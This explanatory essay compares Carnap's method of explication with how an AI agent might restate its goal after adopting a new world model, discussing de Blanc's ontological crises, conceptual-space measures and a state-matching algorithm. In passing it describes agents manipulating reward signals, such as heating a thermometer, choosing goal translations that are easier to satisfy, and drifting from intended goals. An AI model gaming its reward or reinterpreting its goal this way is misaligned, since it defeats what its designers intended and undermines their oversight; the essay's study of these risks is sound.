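# Can criteria for good explication guide an AI that must restate its goals in a new ontology?

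## What is explication, and why compare it with an AI's goal translation?

Explication means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place for a stated purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) introduced the term in the 1940s and set out the method most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Scientists use the method constantly, mostly without calling it explication. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) gives the example of mineralogists, who explicated "hardness" by defining it in terms of scratching tests.

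An artificial agent may have to do something similar to its own goal. Suppose its designers wrote the goal in the terms of one model of the world, and the agent later adopts a better model in which those terms no longer apply. Goal translation means restating the old goal in the new model's terms. Hardly anyone has written about explication and goal translation together. The comparison is an inference from two separate literatures, and neither Carnap nor the AI researchers who described the translation problem argued for it.

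### A goal that loses its terms

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early statement of the AI problem. An agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and properties it uses to model the world and predict the results of its actions. The agent ranks those results with a utility function, which gives each state in the ontology a number for how well it meets the agent's goal.

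De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a set temperature. In classical physics the movement of atoms determines temperature, so a programmer can write the goal as a calculation over atoms. Then the agent learns quantum physics. In the new ontology atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and they may not appear at all, so nothing supplies the inputs to the old calculation. The agent can predict outcomes better than before, but it cannot rank them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's goal is not well defined in its new ontology and the agent cannot plan towards it until it resolves the problem. Human physicists did carry the concept of temperature over into quantum theory, so a good answer exists in this case, but the agent has no procedure for finding it.

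Designers may not be able to avoid the problem by writing the goal in the better ontology from the start, because programmers can only assign utilities by hand to states they understand, and an ontology that an agent has learned from experience may be opaque to them. They could instead define the goal over the agent's percepts, its raw inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. For example, an agent rewarded for a high thermometer reading can heat the thermometer itself.

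A goal can also stop matching what people intended because the world changes. Before the twentieth century people defined death as the stopping of the heart, and the definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always came together. Surgery then made it possible for a heart to stop without the other two. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Extrapolation* that a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. They use the term "model splintering" for cases where conditions have changed so much that once-valid concepts no longer are. They expect it almost everywhere, because they think all human concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of correlated features, and correlations can break.

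De Blanc's agent gets no answer from its old rule, whereas the police AI promptly gets a wrong one.

People repaired the concept of death by moving to "brain death", and Franklin and colleagues expect the concept to change again if medicine ever learns to reconstruct brains. De Blanc ends his paper by noting that humans face ontological crises too, and suggests finding out what cognitive algorithms they use to resolve them. Explication is a reasonable place to look, because Carnap wrote down a procedure and some standards for judging its results.

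### Carnap's method

Carnap defined explication as "the transformation of an inexact prescientific concept" into an exact one (quoted in Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015, *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*). The old concept is the explicandum and the new one is the explicatum. Carnap later required only that the explicatum be more precise than the explicandum.

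Explication has two steps. The explicator first clarifies the explicandum informally, with examples of uses that are meant and uses that are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* illustrates how narrow the target can be with the logician Alfred Tarski, who explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence" but not in "true friend". The explicator then specifies the explicatum by giving explicit rules for its use, in the terms of the theory in which it will be used. A definition is ideal, though Carnap accepted looser methods.

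He gave four criteria for the result:

- **Similarity:** people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have so far used the explicandum, though Carnap allowed "considerable differences".
- **Exactness:** explicit rules govern the explicatum and connect it to a system of other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** the explicatum helps in stating many general laws, or many theorems if the concept belongs to logic.
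- **Simplicity:** the definition, and the laws in which the concept appears, are as simple as the other three criteria allow.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and Carnap held that no explicatum is the correct one. Brun explains that because the explicandum is inexact, several explicata can be more or less adequate to it, depending on the role the new concept is to play. The criteria as Carnap left them are advice to a thoughtful person, and are still some way from anything a machine could compute.

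Carnap's best-known example is the concept of fish. In everyday speech, "fish" once meant roughly any animal living in water, including whales. Zoologists found that these animals had little else in common, while a smaller group, the cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates that have gills throughout life, shared far more properties. They built a new concept around this smaller group, which Carnap called Piscis and which excluded whales. The two concepts, he wrote, "do not even approximately coincide". Piscis was preferable because it was more fruitful. *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus, 2011) quotes Carnap as saying that it "allows more general statements" than any concept closer to the old one. Zoologists can infer much more about an animal's body from knowing that it belongs to Piscis than from knowing only that it lives in water, which is true of trout, squid and dolphins alike.

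Justus adds that the example is dated. Biologists now exclude mammals mainly based on descent, and only secondarily on shared features such as gills. The example still works, though, because biologists still draw the boundary to suit their theory.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck conclude from the case that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension in every explication. An explicatum is fruitful because it reveals things that the explicandum could not, and it can do so only by differing from the explicandum. On their account, some mismatch with the old concept is therefore intended, and in zoology that mismatch is useful.

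### An agent that protects fish

Suppose an agent's designers told it to protect fish, in the old sense of the word, which includes whales. Its utility function rises with the number of fish alive. The agent studies zoology, adopts the zoologists' ontology and has to restate its goal in those terms. If it replaces "fish" with the zoologists' explicatum, Piscis, it stops protecting whales. It may even harm them, because many whales eat members of Piscis, which gives the agent a reason to reduce the number of whales.

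Piscis is the better concept for the zoologists' work. But Carnap's fruitfulness measures how many laws a concept supports, which has no bearing on why anybody wanted sea animals protected. A change that improves a theory can therefore change the goal.

The example is easier than an ontological crisis. The zoologists' ontology still contains whales, and the phrase "animal living in water" still makes sense in it, so the agent could restate its old goal without loss. It could use Piscis for prediction and keep the old concept for valuing, much as fishmongers, Brun remarks, still use the everyday concept without trouble. An explicator with a zoologist's purposes would choose Piscis even though the old concept is still available. De Blanc's temperature agent can't restate its old goal without loss, so it needs a way to tell tolerable departures from bad ones.

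In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson complained that giving exact scientific concepts to someone puzzled by everyday ones changes the subject without solving that person's problem. *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* (Schroeder and Preston, 2019) revisits the exchange in which he made this complaint. An agent that changes the subject when it restates its goal will act on a different goal.

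### Where the two tasks are alike and where they part

Explication and goal translation both start from a concept or goal that worked well enough in its old setting. A person or AI has adopted a new system of concepts, usually because it predicts better, and needs something in that system to do what the old concept or goal did. Neither task has a uniquely correct answer.

Carnap spoke of explicating inexact concepts, whereas the temperature agent's utility function was exact in classical terms. This mismatch is minor, because Carnap also allowed that concepts already in scientific use may need explication, and Brun reads "prescientific" as relative to the theory that will receive the new concept. A goal that was exact in the old ontology can be inexact, or worse, by the standards of the new one. On that reading, two of the criteria carry over quite naturally. Similarity would be agreement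 with the old goal in the situations it covered, and exactness would require a definite number for every state in the new ontology. Fruitfulness has no such obvious counterpart, and three differences between the tasks help explain why.

One difference is who makes the choice. In 2006 the member assembly of the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that kept eight planets and excluded Pluto. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats this as a simple and largely unproblematic explication. The astronomers could argue with one another, and nobody was going to judge their success by the number of planets they kept. An agent that translates its own goal will later measure its success by the translation it chose, and some translations are easier to do well on than others.

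Carnap's advice is also somewhat circular for an agent in an ontological crisis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, he left open in principle what makes one language better than another, since people have their own values about what a language should do for them and choose accordingly. The agent cannot simply consult its values, because they are what it is trying to restate. De Blanc prefers to take the choice away from the agent. The programmer writes a utility function for one comprehensible ontology, and an automatic procedure translates it into all the others before anyone switches the agent on. The programmer must then choose the procedure well without knowing which of those ontologies the agent will end up believing.

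The tasks also serve different purposes. Explication, as Brun defines it, re-engineers concepts for theoretical purposes. He separates it from re-engineering for other purposes, which has the same structure but different criteria. Temperature, another of Carnap's examples, shows how different purposes can call for different concepts. People first sorted things into hot, warm and cold, then compared them as warmer and colder, and only later measured degrees. The measurement does not always match the feeling, since an object at a constant temperature can feel warmer at one time than at another because the person's body has changed. Justus reports Carnap's view that the scientific concept overrules the older one whenever the two disagree. That is plainly right in physics, but it would defeat the purpose of a heating system meant to stop a feverish patient from feeling cold.

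The philosopher Patrick Maher answers worries of this kind by arguing that the new concept, or explicatum, replaces the old one only in certain contexts or for certain purposes, so nobody has to give up the everyday word. Schroeder and Preston object that this weakens the claim that the new concept serves the same purposes as the old. Even if Maher is right about explication in philosophy, his reply does little to resolve the worry about goals. An agent's utility function governs all its plans, so once the agent has replaced it, there is no everyday context in which the old one still operates.

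The last difference is that a bad explication is easier to reverse than a bad goal translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that explication is open-ended: people can explicate the same concept again, more precisely, and several explicata can exist side by side. A later assembly could readmit Pluto, and little besides textbooks would have to change. But an agent acts on its translation in the meantime, and correcting its goal later does not bring back the whales. How much harm follows depends partly on whether anyone notices the error. The online reference entry *Ontological crisis* says that people may detect the changed goals and safely fix them, or the changes may go undetected until something goes wrong.

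Repeated explication makes this harder. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe a chain of explications in ancient logic, from live debate in Plato's Academy to Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument, and then to his formal system of syllogisms. Each stage was more exact than the last but covered fewer arguments. The definition left out induction and analogy, which debaters used regularly, and the formal system covered only arguments with two premises, each in one of a few fixed forms. Logicians could always return to what they had left out, because people never stopped arguing by analogy. An agent that discarded each old goal as it adopted the next could drift a long way through steps that each looked small, and it would have no earlier goal to return to.

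### Whether a crisis has to happen at all

All of this assumes that an agent can have an ontological crisis. A commenter in an online forum discussion argued that some agents can't, namely those whose designers give them a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be before any evidence comes in, and define their utility function over the same possibilities. The commenter argued that such an agent never abandons its ontology, because surprising evidence only shifts probability among these possibilities. If the prior is rich enough, the agent models new phenomena using the concepts it already has. Otherwise, it grows more and more confused. In either case, its utility function still applies, unchanged.

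The argument looks sound for the agents it describes. A temperature agent of this type would explain quantum effects by inventing ever stranger forces between classical atoms, and would keep computing temperature from those atoms. The agent avoids a crisis this way, but that doesn't make it safe. The commenter conceded that a utility function written by humans might then no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended. The agent would have no reason to notice this problem.

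The objection applies to agents with a fixed space of hypotheses and a goal stated in the same terms. It does not apply to de Blanc's agent, which is designed to replace one ontology with another, or to a system that forms its own concepts from data, since no designer stated that system's prior and goal in a shared vocabulary. The commenter thought it quite unlikely that people would build AI in the way the objection requires. AIXI avoids the need to translate its goal for a separate reason, which is that its goal refers only to its inputs, but this leaves it with the proxy problem that de Blanc described.

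An agent would still have to do most of the work of goal translation if it could predict with any models but had to assign value only in the terms of its original ontology. To value anything it predicts, it would first have to work out which old states each new state corresponds to.

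## Can Carnap's criteria be stated precisely enough for a machine?

To apply Carnap's four criteria, a machine would need something it can calculate, such as a number for how similar a new concept is to the old one. *Explicating 'Explication' via Conceptual Spaces* (De Benedetto, 2020) defines such calculations by treating concepts as shapes. De Benedetto wrote for philosophers and did not apply his definitions to an AI agent's goal. Similarity and exactness are fairly easy to compute, though harder to compute well. Fruitfulness is less easy to compute because it depends on what somebody wants the concept for.

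### Concepts as regions of a space

De Benedetto borrows the theory of conceptual spaces from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. Each axis of a conceptual space represents a quality, such as size or brightness. An object is a point in the space, and the distance between two objects represents how different they are. A concept is a region. "Red", for example, is a region in a space whose axes are hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers usually construct a space by fitting it to many human judgements of similarity.

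The best examples of a concept, its prototypes, fix the borders of its region. In the simplest version, each concept has one prototype, and a point belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest. A vague concept has a whole area of equally good prototypes, so its borders depend on which one is chosen. In the theory, a point is a clear case of the concept if it falls inside the borders for every possible choice of prototypes, and a borderline case if it falls inside for only some choices.

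Suppose that every temperature from 0 to 10 degrees is a prototype of "cold" and every temperature from 30 to 40 degrees is a prototype of "warm". If we pick one prototype from each range, the border between the concepts lies halfway between the two picks. It is at 15 degrees if the picks are 0 and 30, and at 25 if they are 10 and 40. Anything below 15 is therefore clearly cold, anything above 25 is clearly warm, and the temperatures in between are borderline. The degree to which a temperature counts as cold is the share of possible picks that place it on the cold side of the border, which is one half for water at 20 degrees.

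Exactness can then be measured by the size of the borderline regions. On the strictest reading, which De Benedetto takes from the philosopher Joseph Hanna, the explicatum must have no borderline cases. A milder reading requires it to have fewer than the explicandum, and the mildest, Brun's, requires only that it not have more. Simplicity can also be measured, as the smallest number of corner points needed to draw the region, and De Benedetto uses it to choose between explicata that are otherwise equally good.

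He tries the method on temperature. An imaginary person dips her arms into ten buckets of water and sorts them into cold, tepid, warm and hot. She can't decide whether two of the buckets are cold or tepid, or whether another two are tepid or warm. A thermometer with fixed cut-offs at 20, 40 and 65 degrees settles all four cases. A machine could easily run this procedure. However, a first cut-off at 19 or 23 degrees would have settled the cases just as well, because any sharp cut-off counts as exact. For an agent whose goal is to keep people out of the cold, the position of the cut-off matters much more than its sharpness.

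### How much of the old concept has to survive

Hanna reads similarity as strictly as he reads exactness. Every clear case of the old concept must be a clear case of the new one, and every clear non-case must remain a non-case, so an explication can only settle borderline cases. Carnap's zoologists fail this test, since whales were clear cases of "fish" before the zoologists excluded them from the concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine once proposed a looser standard, on which the old cases have to survive only in favoured contexts. An agent could apply this standard if it were given a list of those contexts, but a designer who could write the list would already have done much of the translation.

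Brun proposed two steps. The explicator first forms an intermediate concept that shares at least some clear cases with the old one, then pairs each of the intermediate concept's clear cases with a different clear case of the new concept. De Benedetto remarks that almost any explication meets this requirement. Brun accepts this for single concepts but expects the requirement to matter more for whole systems of them. De Benedetto also mentions a stronger version, in which every function from the intermediate concept to the new one must keep different cases different. That version is far too strong, because there is always a function that sends all the intermediate concept's clear cases to a single new case, so no intermediate concept with two or more clear cases could pass.

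His own suggestion is to leave individual cases fairly free and preserve the large-scale structure of the space, so that things far apart in the old space stay roughly as far apart in the new one. For this he uses a notion from geometry called a quasi-isometry. Let d₁ be distance in the old space and d₂ distance in the new one. A function f from the old space to the new is a quasi-isometry if there are constants A ≥ 1, B ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0 such that, for all old points x and y,

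(1/A)·d₁(x, y) − B ≤ d₂(f(x), f(y)) ≤ A·d₁(x, y) + B,

and every point of the new space lies within distance C of f(x) for some old point x. The constant A limits how much the map may stretch or shrink distances, B allows a fixed error on top, and C limits how far any new point may lie from everything that came from the old space.

Any function between two spaces of finite size meets this definition if the constants are large enough, so only the limits on the constants can exclude a function. De Benedetto bases his limits on the diameter of a space, the largest distance between any two of its points. He requires A + B to be at most the larger of the two diameters, and C to be at most the diameter of the new space.

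These limits are too loose, as a simple example (not De Benedetto's) shows. If the old and new spaces both have diameter 10, a map that sends every old point to the same new point meets the limits with A = 2, B = 5 and C = 10. The distance between any two images is zero, which satisfies the inequality because the left side is at most 10/2 − 5 = 0 and the right side is at least 5. Every new point is within 10 of the chosen one, and A + B is 7, which is less than 10. Yet the map erases every distinction the old concept drew. An agent that translated its goal with this map would have to give all the old situations the same value, including a room at the right temperature and a room on fire.

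Scrambled maps also pass. If different old points are always at least one unit apart, every function between two spaces of this size passes with A = 2 and B = 8. The limit on C excludes nothing, because no two points of a space are further apart than its diameter.

The sum A + B is also defective because it adds a pure number to a distance, which makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. In the original units, almost everything passed the test. If one measures the same two spaces in units ten times as large, both diameters become 1. Since A is at least 1, the limit then forces A = 1 and B = 0, so only a map that preserves every distance exactly can pass.

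A designer could try to repair the test by limiting A times B instead. Two old points can merge into one new point only if the distance between them is no greater than that product, so a low limit would stop very different things from merging. De Benedetto's other worked example shows why a low limit is hard to defend. He imagines a zoo of nine animals and scores them by how much of their time they spend in water, from 0 for the zebra and the lion to 10 for the tuna and the shark. The whale scores 9, so it is nine units from the zebra. In the new space, distances come from a biological classification tree, and the distance between the whale and the zebra is zero because both are mammals. If each animal maps to itself, A times B must therefore be at least 9, on a scale that only goes up to 10, for Carnap's own favourite explication to pass.

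De Benedetto chooses A = 2 and a B of at least 5, explaining that the whales require a B this large. But with B = 5, every map satisfies the inequality, even one that swaps the tuna with the lion, because the left side is never above zero, the right side is never below 5, and no two animals in the new space are more than 3 apart. Setting B at 4.5, the lowest value that works for the whale when A is 2, would exclude the map that sends everything to one point. But it would still allow a map to merge any two animals that are nine units apart or less.

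The quasi-isometry also relates only the two spaces, not the positions of the two concepts inside them. De Benedetto combines it with three further requirements. The new concept must have fewer borderline cases than the old one and at least as many clear cases, and its region must be convex, which means that anything between two members is also a member. Piscis meets all of these. A further check shows that "tetrapod", the group of amphibians, reptiles and mammals, also meets them as the new version of "fish". In this zoo it has no borderline cases, it forms a complete branch of the tree, and it has six members where the old concept had three clear ones. An agent told to protect fish could therefore meet all of these requirements while protecting the lion and not the tuna.

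De Benedetto offers these limits as one example and does not endorse any reading as the correct one. He names stricter alternatives, such as preserving distances exactly among the prototypes or setting different limits for different parts of the space. Exact preservation among prototypes would rule out the one-point map wherever the prototypes differ. So would another requirement he describes, that distinctions be finer in the new space than in the old. However, he leaves that requirement out of his combination, and the whale and the zebra would violate it. The failures above result from one choice of constants, and a careful designer could write a better similarity test that a machine could run.

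Geometry alone won't determine which differences matter. A live fish and one that died a minute ago have nearly the same size, shape and chemistry, so they lie close together in most spaces one might build from similarity judgements. A translation could merge them and keep an excellent similarity score, even though no difference is more important for a goal about keeping fish alive. Conceptual spaces can give some axes more weight than others, which would help, but choosing the weights requires knowing what the concept is for.

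### What the geometry takes for granted

De Benedetto assumes that conceptual spaces can represent both concepts and that, if the concepts lie in different spaces, a suitable structure-preserving map between the spaces already exists. He doubts that very abstract concepts such as truth fit into a conceptual space. In both of his worked examples, the map is easy to find because the same buckets or the same animals appear on each side. De Blanc's temperature agent has to match atoms to quantum states, and finding that correspondence is most of its problem. De Benedetto's map also runs from the old space to the new, whereas an agent that wants to value a newly predicted state has to get from the new state back to the old ones. His geometry does not show whether a machine can compute that correspondence.

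The distances are also a difficulty. People can judge how alike two buckets of water feel, but they can't judge how alike two states are in an ontology they don't understand. The agent could supply the distances, but people who used them to check the translation would be relying on the system they were checking.

The other assumption is that only relations between the two concepts count towards an explication's adequacy. This excludes a concept's usefulness to the surrounding theory, which is what Carnap meant by fruitfulness. De Benedetto acknowledges this and offers the shape of the concept's region as a substitute. The strongest version requires the region to be convex. A weaker one requires everything between a member and a prototype to be a member, and a still weaker one requires the region to be in one piece. Gärdenfors had suggested that natural concepts are convex, and De Benedetto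 reasons that an explicatum with the same shape should be easy to use, much as engineers try to make products user-friendly. That is reasonable, but a concept can easily be convex without being fruitful. For example, the temperatures between 19 and 23.7 degrees form a convex region that appears in no law of physics.

De Benedetto uses this substitute to answer Dutilh Novaes and Reck's claim that similarity and fruitfulness are always in tension. He is right that the two do not conflict on his readings, because similarity limits the large-scale arrangement of the space while fruitfulness concerns only the shape of one region inside it. But the tension Dutilh Novaes and Reck described came from an explicatum's power to reveal new things, which has little to do with the shape of a region. De Benedetto removes the conflict mainly by leaving out the part of fruitfulness that caused it.

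### Fruitfulness depends on somebody's goals

A machine could try to apply Carnap's own measure by counting the laws or theorems that a concept helps to state. But De Benedetto points out that any formal concept yields infinitely many true generalisations, so the count is useless unless someone can say which of them are worth having.

In 2008 the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that universal laws are the wrong target for much of science, including biology and the earth sciences. He proposed judging a concept by the significant questions it helps to answer. A question can be significant for practical reasons or because people are curious about it. For the concept of a gene, his examples included how to find the genes in a fully sequenced genome and how to compare genomes by their complexity. Dutilh Novaes and Reck also go beyond counting laws. They hold that a fruitful explicatum produces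 new knowledge and improves the user's position, in practice as well as in theory. They also judge exactness by whether it serves fruitfulness, because precision for its own sake can obscure something that was clear before.

With each of these proposals, the measure depends less on the concept and more on the person using it. The relevant-goals account of fruitfulness goes furthest. On this account, an explicatum is fruitful to the extent that adopting it would help achieve the relevant theoretical goals, which are those the explicator is pursuing in that particular explication. A goal is theoretical if achieving it would improve some theory, for instance by making it more consistent, wider in scope or better at explaining things.

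The International Astronomical Union's decision about Pluto shows how the account works. Its members considered two definitions of "planet". Under the draft definition, a planet orbits the Sun and is massive enough for its own gravity to have pulled it into a ball. Pluto meets both conditions, and so does Eris, a similar distant body whose discovery had made the old list of nine planets look arbitrary. The definition the assembly adopted also requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris, which neither Pluto nor Eris has done.

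Two of the astronomers' goals bear on the choice: clearly defined names, and a classification that reflected their current understanding of the solar system. The two definitions meet the first goal about equally well. Both improve on a bare list, but both leave some borderline cases unclear, since someone still has to decide how round a body must be or how clear its neighbourhood must be.

The adopted definition better reflects current understanding than the draft does. The astronomer Steven Soter compared the mass of each body with the total mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. The ratio is above 5,000 for each of the eight planets, but only 0.33 for the largest asteroid, 0.1 for Eris and 0.07 for Pluto. A cut-off almost anywhere in this gap, such as 100, gives the same eight planets. The gap arises because, as a planetary system develops, a single body may come to dominate at a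 given distance from the star and sweep up or scatter the smaller objects around it. A high ratio marks a body that has finished this process. The extra condition therefore reflects how the solar system formed, which the draft does not.

Given the masses and orbits, a machine could calculate the ratios, find the gap and draw the line, but it could not get the astronomers' goals from those data. If the assembly had mainly wanted to group together worlds with similar geology, roundness would have mattered more, and the draft might well have been the more fruitful definition, even with every measurement the same. The relevant-goals account therefore has no general algorithm for comparing the fruitfulness of two concepts. On this account, academics must judge case by case, and two people with the same goals may disagree without either being mistaken. Explicators also have a good deal of control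 over the measure, since the goals are theirs, which is worrying if the explicator is a system that gains from a convenient answer.

### Why an agent cannot use fruitfulness to find its own goal

The astronomers' goals did not depend on the meaning of "planet", so they could use those goals to choose between definitions. An agent in an ontological crisis, by contrast, is trying to work out what its goal means in the new ontology.

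As stated, the relevant-goals account has the same fault that made the whales lose their protection. It counts only theoretical goals, so it excludes goals like keeping whales alive or a room warm, which do not improve any theory. Fixing this by counting practical goals too would be circular, because the agent would be judging each translation by the goal it is translating.

Choosing a translation by how well it serves the agent's goal is circular. Let u be the agent's old utility function, and let v and w be two candidate translations of it into the new ontology. To find out which candidate serves the goal better, the agent has to evaluate the outcomes that each would lead it to bring about. It cannot use u, because u is not defined on states of the new ontology. If it uses v, then v wins, since by definition no plan scores higher on v than the plan that maximises v, and the same holds for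 w. The agent could instead compare the highest score any plan gets on v with the highest score any plan gets on w, but the two functions have no common unit, so the comparison would favour whichever translation assigned larger numbers.

This argument is an inference from the accounts of fruitfulness, and none of the philosophers discussed here makes it. It does not count against explication as people practise it, and *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology* (De Benedetto 2023) helps to explain why. The paper compares explication with the transfer principles of nineteenth-century geometry, which turn theorems about one kind of object into theorems about another. In the projective geometry of the plane, for example, swapping "point" and "line" in a theorem produces a second theorem. Such principles preserve a definite class of properties, the projective ones. On this comparison, an explication preserves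 what a concept does for a given task, and the explicators choose the criteria. They therefore have the task before they begin, and they judge the result from outside the new framework. An agent translating its only goal has no such outside position, and would have to make up the task as it went along.

People revise their aims and concepts together. Astronomers, for example, began by asking whether Eris was a planet and soon had to ask the same about Pluto. They then questioned whether "planet" was a useful category at all, and eventually sought a definition that fitted current knowledge. They could change their immediate aim because they kept many others, including a general wish to understand the solar system. An agent could avoid circularity in the same way if it had a standard that did not depend on the goal it was translating.

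### Looking for a standard outside the circle

Predictive success is the most tempting standard, because a machine can measure it without consulting anyone's values. Dutilh Novaes and Reck illustrate fruitfulness with statistical prediction rules, which are simple formulas fitted to past data. In one study of the kind they describe, 14 trained counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students after a 45-minute interview with each. The counsellors also had the students' school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the counsellors. Another formula uses three weather measurements to forecast the future price of Bordeaux wines, much more accurately than experts who taste the wines young. Dutilh Novaes and Reck do not claim that these rules are explications in the full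 sense, but the rules show that exactness can have measurable benefits.

In each of these cases, however, somebody had already decided what was worth predicting. An agent usually has to translate its goals because a new ontology predicted better than the old one, so predictive success has already selected the ontology before the translation starts. A utility function makes no predictions. "Protect Piscis" and "protect everything that lives in water" are compatible with the same zoology, so predictive success cannot separate them. It does avoid the circle, and it may help to discard candidates that rest on meaningless distinctions, but it measures how well the agent understands the world, which does not determine what the agent was supposed to do.

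An agent with several goals might instead rely on those that survived the change. Suppose the fish-protecting agent also has the goal of keeping coastal villages fed, and this goal is still well defined after the agent learns zoology. If its designers wanted fish protected for the villages' sake, the agent can compare translations by how much food the villages would get, which avoids circularity. This fits an idea mentioned by Dutilh Novaes and Reck, that two concepts might count as similar because of a "continuity of purposes", whether or not they cover the same things. They think this may be the most promising way for a pragmatist to understand similarity, and also the one that philosophers have explored least. Designers could apply the idea by recording why they wanted each goal, as well as the goal itself.

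This works only for a goal that served some other goal. If the designers wanted whales to live for the whales' own sake, the villages' food supply doesn't show what "fish" should now mean. Recorded purposes must also be stated in the terms of some ontology, and the next change may upset those terms too. Whether a goal survives depends on whether its terms do, not on its importance. If the temperature agent had a minor second goal of saving electricity, and only that goal survived the change, the agent would prefer the translation of "the room is at 20 degrees" that needed the least power. That would be one that counts the room as being at 20 degrees whatever the heaters are doing. De Blanc's original agent has only one goal, so it would have no surviving goal to guide the translation.

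The remaining possibility is to use the goals of the agent's principals, the people it acts for. The principals would then be the explicators, with the agent as their instrument. Their goals still hold when the agent changes its model of the world, so someone who wanted sea animals protected can object that the definition of Piscis leaves out whales. But on the relevant-goals account, the relevant goals belong to whoever performs the explication, which here is the agent. The designers would therefore have to add a rule that the principals' goals count instead.

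That rule removes the circularity, at least in principle, and it tests the right thing, since the translation was meant to keep the agent doing what its principals wanted. But the principals' goals are framed in their own ontology, which may be close to the one the agent has just left. The agent also needs a way to identify its principals and what they want, and a definition of "want" based on an outdated model of the human mind could fail just as the old definition of temperature did.

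Asking people directly would avoid part of this problem, if they can understand the question. They understand what a whale is, but they may not understand the states of an ontology that an agent has learned for itself. To offer them a choice, the agent would have to describe each new state in terms of old ones, for instance by saying that a certain quantum state is what they would call a warm room. It can do that only if it already knows which old states the new state corresponds to.

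## Can a machine compute which new states correspond to the old ones?

De Benedetto's geometry depends on already having a suitable map between the old and new concepts. De Blanc tried to compute such a map from the two models alone, and tested the method on an example small enough to check by hand. The method gives a sensible answer there, but partly because the goal in that example is easy to translate into the new model.

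### Matching two models by what they predict

The method applies to finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Both the move and the reading may involve chance.

A few tables of probabilities describe the whole model. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ (the x is a label, not a power), and each column of that matrix lists the probabilities of the possible next states given one present state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models may have different numbers of states, but they are linked by having the same actions and sensor readings.

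To translate its goal, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be probabilistic, assigning each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a new state maps with probability 0.7 to an old state of utility 1, and otherwise to one of utility 0, the new state has value 0.7.

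De Blanc wanted the map to meet three requirements:

- It should depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone has labelled the states.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure under different names, the map should pair each state with its counterpart.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, the map should come close to such a pairing.

The last requirement matters most in practice, since an agent would have no reason to switch to an isomorphic model. De Blanc expected this requirement to apply because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble that reality and each other.

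An isomorphism has an inverse, so the method also looks for a second map, ψ, from old states to new. (The paper writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Together, the two maps should make the models bisimilar, meaning that each can simulate the other. To simulate the effect of action x on a new state, the agent translates the state into old terms with φ, applies the old transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translates the result back with ψ. Read from right to left, these steps form the product ψT₀ˣφ, which should be close to the new model's own matrix T₁ˣ. The old model's sensor predictions for translated states should also match the new model's predictions, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. Both conditions must also hold with the models' roles exchanged.

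The Kullback–Leibler divergence supplies the measure of closeness. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is the sum of p·log₂(p/q) over all outcomes. Suppose that an action is certain to lead to one particular state. If the approximation gave that state probability 1, the divergence is zero. It is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and infinite for 0. Let D(P‖Q) be the total divergence over all the columns of two matrices, with P as the truth. The method looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

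Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

(The paper's printed formula also applies a map between states to the sensor readings, which are not states. The sensor terms above follow its text instead.)

A program searches for the map by hill-climbing. It starts from random maps, makes small changes, keeps those that reduce the total, and stops when no small change helps. It may stop at a local optimum, a map that is better than similar maps but not necessarily the best overall.

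A commenter in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early online discussion of the paper, asked why the method uses this divergence, which gives a different answer if the truth and the approximation are swapped. The paper gives no reason. The penalty is infinite for any map that makes a possible event look impossible, so the method rules out such maps. Another commenter thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", given how many hard philosophical problems are involved in choosing an ontology. That may be right about the general problem, but a specific algorithm at least shows where the philosophical problems arise.

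### Four cells that turn out to be five

In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function assigns 1 to that cell and 0 to the others. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

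The program found several local optima. This is the best result from ten runs:

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Chance of returning to the same new cell after a round trip | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0.276 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The new middle cell corresponds almost equally to the old second and third cells.

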